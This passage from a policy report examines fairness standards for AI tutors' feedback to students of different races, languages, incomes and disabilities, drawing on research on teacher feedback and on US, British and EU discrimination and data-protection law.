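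These standards lead to different conclusions about feedback for English learners. Tan and colleagues found that when a prompt labeled an essay's writer an English learner, comments focused more on grammar and less on argument. Suppose an essay contains tense errors and a claim without evidence. Without the label, the tutor makes one comment on tense and one asking for evidence. The table shows three ways a tutor might change this feedback when the label is added.

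| Feedback | Same answer | Equal quality | Equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners get a second grammar comment instead of the request for evidence | Unfair | Unfair | Depends on what students learn |
| English learners get both original comments and an explanation of the past tense | Unfair | Fair if the student needs the explanation | Depends on what students learn |
| Every student gets only grammar comments | Fair | Unfair to students with weak arguments | Depends on what students learn |

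Requiring the same answer for every student is the easiest standard to apply, because nobody has to decide what good feedback is. But it rules out differences that help students as well as those based on harmful stereotypes, and a tutor could meet it while teaching every student equally badly.

The equal-quality standard treats the first two rows differently. The claim lacks evidence whoever wrote it, so the label is no reason to drop that comment. The label could be a reason to explain the past tense, since one student may have made a slip while another may not know the rule. In some essays, grammar should be fixed first because readers cannot follow an argument in broken sentences, but this is equally true for English learners and native speakers. To apply the standard, teachers who had not seen the label could list each essay's main weaknesses, and researchers could count how many the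 feedback addressed.

Comparing students with the same need can still miss a problem. Suppose a tutor ignores labels, but addresses 80% of the main weaknesses in fluent essays and only 50% in essays with many language errors. If 90% of native speakers and 20% of English learners write fluently, and all essays have the same number of main weaknesses, the tutor addresses 77% of native speakers' weaknesses and 56% of English learners'. A test that changed only the label would find no difference, but the tutor still breaks the equal-quality standard because it meets one kind of need worse than another.

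Equal outcomes can mean equal results or equal progress. If native speakers score 60 and English learners 40, a tutor that adds ten points to both produces equal progress but leaves the 20-point gap unchanged. The choice of test also matters, since grammar-only feedback might look successful on a test of correct sentences and harmful on a test of argument. Results also depend on much besides the tutor, which is why the University of Maryland trial could not explain the larger loss among first-generation students. A gap in outcomes is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not show what caused it.

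Equal quality is the best of these standards for tutoring because it fits the purpose of teaching. The other two are still useful as checks. A paired test shows differences that teachers should examine, and learning results show whether the feedback teachers rate highly helps students learn.

### The case for using identity

A tutor that knows nothing about a student still has to choose examples, vocabulary and a starting level, and its choices will tend to suit the majority. Tan and colleagues make a related point about schools, where White and male students are often the unstated norm. On this view, leaving identity out of the prompt keeps a default that fits some students better than others.

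Cultural relevance is one reason to treat students differently. The education researcher Gloria Ladson-Billings argued in *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (1995) that teachers should connect lessons to students' own cultures while still demanding academic success. For example, batting averages are a poor way to teach averages to a student who has never watched baseball.

Disability is a stronger reason to treat students differently. A student who uses a screen reader cannot use an unlabelled diagram, and a tutor that waited for evidence that the student was struggling would waste the lesson. Students may also want a tutor to take account of who they are. If a girl says she would like to read about women in physics, a tutor that ignored her request in order to treat all students the same would serve her worse.

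In each of these cases, however, a more specific fact would be more useful than the group label. The tutor can act on "describe diagrams in words" more easily than on "disabled." "Has never watched baseball" rules out the bad example without a guess about ethnicity. Ladson-Billings based her theory on teachers who knew their students and the surrounding community. A model given only the word "Hispanic" has no information about either, so it has little to draw on except common beliefs about the group.

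A student's past work also soon becomes a better guide than the label "English learner". Suppose 40% of English learners and 10% of other students need help with verb tenses. Suppose also that a paragraph contains several tense errors 80% of the time if the writer needs help and 5% of the time if not. Each paragraph with several tense errors then multiplies the odds that the student needs help by 16.

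| What the tutor has seen | Chance an English learner needs help | Chance another student needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 10% |
| One paragraph with several errors | 91% | 64% |
| Two paragraphs with several errors | 99% | 97% |

The label makes a difference of 27 percentage points after one paragraph and a difference of about three points after two. The calculation assumes that the paragraphs are independent evidence, which overstates how fast a tutor can learn, but the label is still most informative in the first few minutes. A tutor could use those minutes to ask every student whether they would like help with grammar or an explanation in another language.

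This reply does not cover students who don't know what to ask for or don't want to ask. Others may want to discuss an experience of racism, which makes their identity relevant. But they can raise it themselves, and the tutor can respond without a line about race in every prompt.

### What research on human teachers suggests

The psychologist Kent Harber found racial differences in people's feedback long before anyone tested language models for them. In *Feedback to Minorities* (1998), he had White undergraduates comment on poorly written essays, supposedly by a Black or a White fellow student. The undergraduates criticised the essay less when they believed the writer was Black. The difference appeared in comments on content, where judgements are subjective, but not in comments on mechanics such as grammar.

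Harber and colleagues repeated the test in 2012 with 113 White teachers at American middle and high schools. The teachers were more positive about an essay when they thought a Latino student had written it. They were also more positive when they thought the writer was Black, but only if they lacked support from colleagues at their school. One proposed explanation, given in a review by Tan and colleagues, is that teachers hold back criticism because they fear appearing racist.

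Teachers can also disadvantage students by expecting little of them. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at one elementary school that certain pupils were about to make rapid progress. The researchers had picked the names at random. Over the year, those pupils gained about four IQ points more than their classmates, with most of the effect in the first two grades.

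Later research suggests that such effects are usually smaller. Stephen Raudenbush analysed 18 experiments in 1984 and found almost no effect when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before receiving the false information. This fits the argument about past work, since a teacher who has seen what a child can do relies less on what others say. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that the effects of teachers' expectations on students are usually small and tend to fade, but may be larger for students from stigmatised groups.

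Honest criticism need not discourage students. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues studied 44 Black and White seventh-graders whose teachers had written critical comments on their essays. The researchers attached a note to each essay. Half the notes said only that the comments were feedback, while the others gave the teacher's reason for writing them: "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". Students could then choose whether to revise. Among Black students, about 17% of those who got the plain note revised their essays, compared with about 70% of those who got the encouraging one. Among White students, the shares were about 62% and 87%.

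Each of those percentages is based on only about a dozen students, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. In a second experiment, where every student had to revise, the encouraging note also led to better essays. The result suggests that a teacher can give full criticism and reassurance together. It also weakens the case for considering students' identity, because a teacher could attach the note to every essay without knowing anyone's race.

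None of this establishes how AI feedback affects learning. A language model has no reputation to protect, though it may have learned to give lenient feedback from people who did. The patterns also differ in a way that fear of seeming prejudiced would not easily explain. Harber's undergraduates were as critical of a Black writer's grammar as of a White writer's, while the models that Tan and colleagues tested used words such as "spelling" and "grammar" less often with Black students.

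Students may also react differently to a machine. If Yeager's explanation is right, his note works because it gives students a reason to trust that a teacher who criticises them is not prejudiced. The same note might mean little from a program that writes it to everyone. Developers in England would also have difficulty using it, because the UK Department for Education expects AI tutors to avoid flattery, "I" statements and anything else that implies a personality, according to *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026. A tutor could still state the standard an essay should reach and name a strength that the student can build on, but an experiment with real students would be needed to find out whether that has the same effect.

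### What a student would have to prove

Discrimination laws mostly apply to schools, so a complaint would usually first target the school that chose the tutor rather than the company that built it. The table shows the main routes for complaints as of December 2026.

| Law | Differences it covers | What the student would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (US) | Race, colour, national origin | The school intentionally treated students differently on one of these grounds |
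| Title IX (US) | Sex | Worse treatment on the basis of sex, with intent usually necessary for damages |
| Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act (US) | Disability | Worse treatment because of a disability, or failure to provide a reasonable accommodation |
| Equal Educational Opportunities Act (US) | Language barriers, among others | The school failed to take appropriate action to overcome the barrier |
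| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Race, sex, disability, religion and others | Worse treatment because of the characteristic, or a general practice that disadvantages the group without justification |
| AI Act (EU), from 2 December 2027 | Risks from certain educational systems, including discrimination | Reasons to think the system breaks the Act, in a complaint to a regulator |

In the experiments on explanations, family income changed the difficulty of the text more consistently than race or gender did. But neither the American civil rights laws nor the Equality Act lists family income as a protected characteristic. A tutor that gave low-income students easier mathematics might therefore not break any discrimination law, unless a student could connect the difference to a protected characteristic such as race.

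A student would find it hard to prove her case under any of these laws, because she sees only one version of each answer. She would need the prompt to find out what information the tutor received about her, and a paired test on the same system to find out whether that information changed the answers. She would also have to show that the difference left her worse off. An explanation half a grade level simpler might not be enough, but repeatedly missing out on advice about her arguments could be.

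### Race and language in American schools

Title VI applies to schools and colleges that receive federal money. Until July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education could act against a school whose neutral policy had a disparate impact, meaning that it unintentionally disadvantaged one racial group. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's summary, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), the school then had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

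The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) ended the department's power to pursue disparate impact cases under Title VI on 24 July. The Justice Department had removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025. Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001.

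The Education Department argues that disparate-impact rules let statistics alone prove discrimination and so pushed schools to consider race to balance their numbers. Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, replied that intent is harder to prove and that enforcement on issues such as access to advanced courses could suffer (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). Her objection applies especially to AI tutors, because a school that buys a biased tutor will rarely have intended the bias.

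Whether the prompt states a student's race now makes a large legal difference. Suppose the tutor gives weaker feedback to students who write in African American English, and no field in the prompt mentions race. This is a disparate impact, and the department will no longer pursue it under Title VI. If the school instead states in the prompt that the student is Black, the student has a better argument, because American courts generally treat an explicit racial classification by a public school as intentional, even without hostility. It is still an open question whether copying a field from a school record into a prompt counts as such a classification. A school would be in a weaker position if it kept the field after an audit showed that Black students got worse answers.

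A school that used students' race to make lessons culturally relevant could face legal trouble even if it meant well. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two colleges in 2023. The Education Department later cited that decision in a letter against diversity programmes in schools, but a court threw out the letter in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Education Department’s DEI Certification Requirement for Schools*. The department seems to have opened at least one investigation into a race-conscious school programme since then. A profile that records a student's interests rather than race avoids this risk.

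Institutions may still be liable for the effects of their policies in some states, including California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm also expects legal challenges to the July rule, partly because the department issued it without asking for public comment.

The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 is probably the most useful law for the English learner. It requires public schools to take appropriate action against language barriers, and students can sue without proving intent to discriminate. Under *Castañeda v. Pickard*, a 1981 federal appeals court decision, a school's language programme must rest on sound educational theory, put that theory into practice and produce results. A student could argue that giving English learners feedback only on grammar excludes them from the lesson on argument. But a court would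 look at the school's whole programme, so one poor writing tool might not violate the Act if teachers covered argument well.

Title VI also protects English learners. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court read it to require language services in schools, as CUNY professor Picciano explains on his blog. Federal support for that reading has weakened. In August 2025, the Education Department withdrew a 2015 letter on how schools should serve English learners, though the letter was never legally binding (Education Week, 2025). In autumn 2026, the Education and Justice departments declared seven civil rights documents "no longer enforceable" (Walsh, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*, 2026). Their subjects include protections for English learners, according to *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (The EDU Ledger, 2026).

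At the start of December the Education Department rescinded 118 more guidance documents (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). One of the documents withdrawn that week addressed AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). Guidance explains a law but cannot change it, so a student still has to prove the same things. But she is less likely to get federal help, and her school has less official advice on what to avoid.

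### Disability in American schools

The July rule did not change disability law, which often requires schools to treat students differently. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers schools that receive federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers public schools. If a student is entitled to have text read aloud and the tutor cannot do so, the school may be breaking the law, even though the tutor gives every student the same text.

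If a tutor simplifies the mathematics because a student's profile lists her as disabled, she could argue that she received a worse education because of her disability and not because of anything she needed. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court made such claims easier to prove. Some lower courts had required students to show that their school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgement, a stricter standard than other disabled people faced, and the Court rejected that requirement. Students who want damages will still usually have to show that the school knew of a likely violation and failed to act.

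### The Equality Act and the English product standards

British law covers unintended effects as well as direct differences in treatment. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, whatever the motive. If a school's AI tutor gave Black students easier work because their profiles stated their race, the school could not defend itself by saying that it meant to help.

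Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the school can show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This definition could cover a tutor that ignores labels but gives poor feedback on essays with many language errors. First language is not a protected characteristic, but race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, so an English learner could argue that the practice disadvantages students from particular countries.

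If a student presents facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the school must prove that none occurred. A well-designed paired test might provide such facts. The Act exempts the content of the curriculum, but not the way a school teaches it. A school may therefore set a difficult novel for everyone, but it may not give students of one race weaker explanations of it. Schools must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students.

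The Department for Education links its product standards to this Act and to the public sector equality duty, which requires state schools to consider how their decisions affect equality. The standards are guidance for England, not law. Developers should test each new version with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users", but the standards on testing do not require paired tests or limit how much answers may differ between groups.

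Some of the other standards are more exact. For example, a tutor should begin with hints or partial steps, ask for the student's own attempt, and only then show a full solution. This is a minimum for every student, so a tutor that gave hints to one group and full solutions to another would not meet it for the second group. A school could check this without deciding how to compare the groups.

### The EU AI Act

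The AI Act classifies some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, and systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. A tutor that marks each answer and uses the marks to choose the next lesson probably falls into this category, while a chatbot that only explains fractions on request may not. The Act exempts some of these systems if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people, so a tutor that relies on a student profile would be unlikely to qualify.

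Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and several other fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the Act has a grace period for some existing systems, so schools may use older tutors without the full protections after that date.

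Even then, the Act will mainly let regulators act against a company, rather than compensate a student for poor explanations. She can complain to a regulator and demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, but the right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her. A refused place on a course might qualify, but a single hint would not. Until the new duties apply, her best route is national discrimination law. An EU directive from 2000 already requires every member state to prohibit direct and indirect racial discrimination in education.

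### Rules on student data

Data protection law can keep an identity field out of a prompt before anyone has to prove discrimination. European and British law are stricter about this than American law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an organisation needs a special justification to use data on ethnic origin or health, and it may use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. A school would struggle to justify giving a fractions tutor a student's race. The Department for Education also expects AI tutors to retain what students tell them only if it directly supports learning or safety monitoring requires it.

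The main American law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, mostly controls who may see them. A school can share records with a company that works under the school's control for an educational purpose. Parents can inspect the records and ask for corrections, but cannot sue under the Act. The Act limits who may receive the family-income field, but sets no rule on how an AI tutor with lawful access should use it.

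Strict privacy rules can make bias harder to find, because nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The AI Omnibus addresses this by extending the legal basis for using personal data in some kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Nixon Peabody notes that American institutions must still keep civil rights compliance data, which may be their best evidence that they applied neutral rules consistently. A school can protect privacy and still check for bias by storing data on students' race and income where auditors can use it but the AI tutor cannot.
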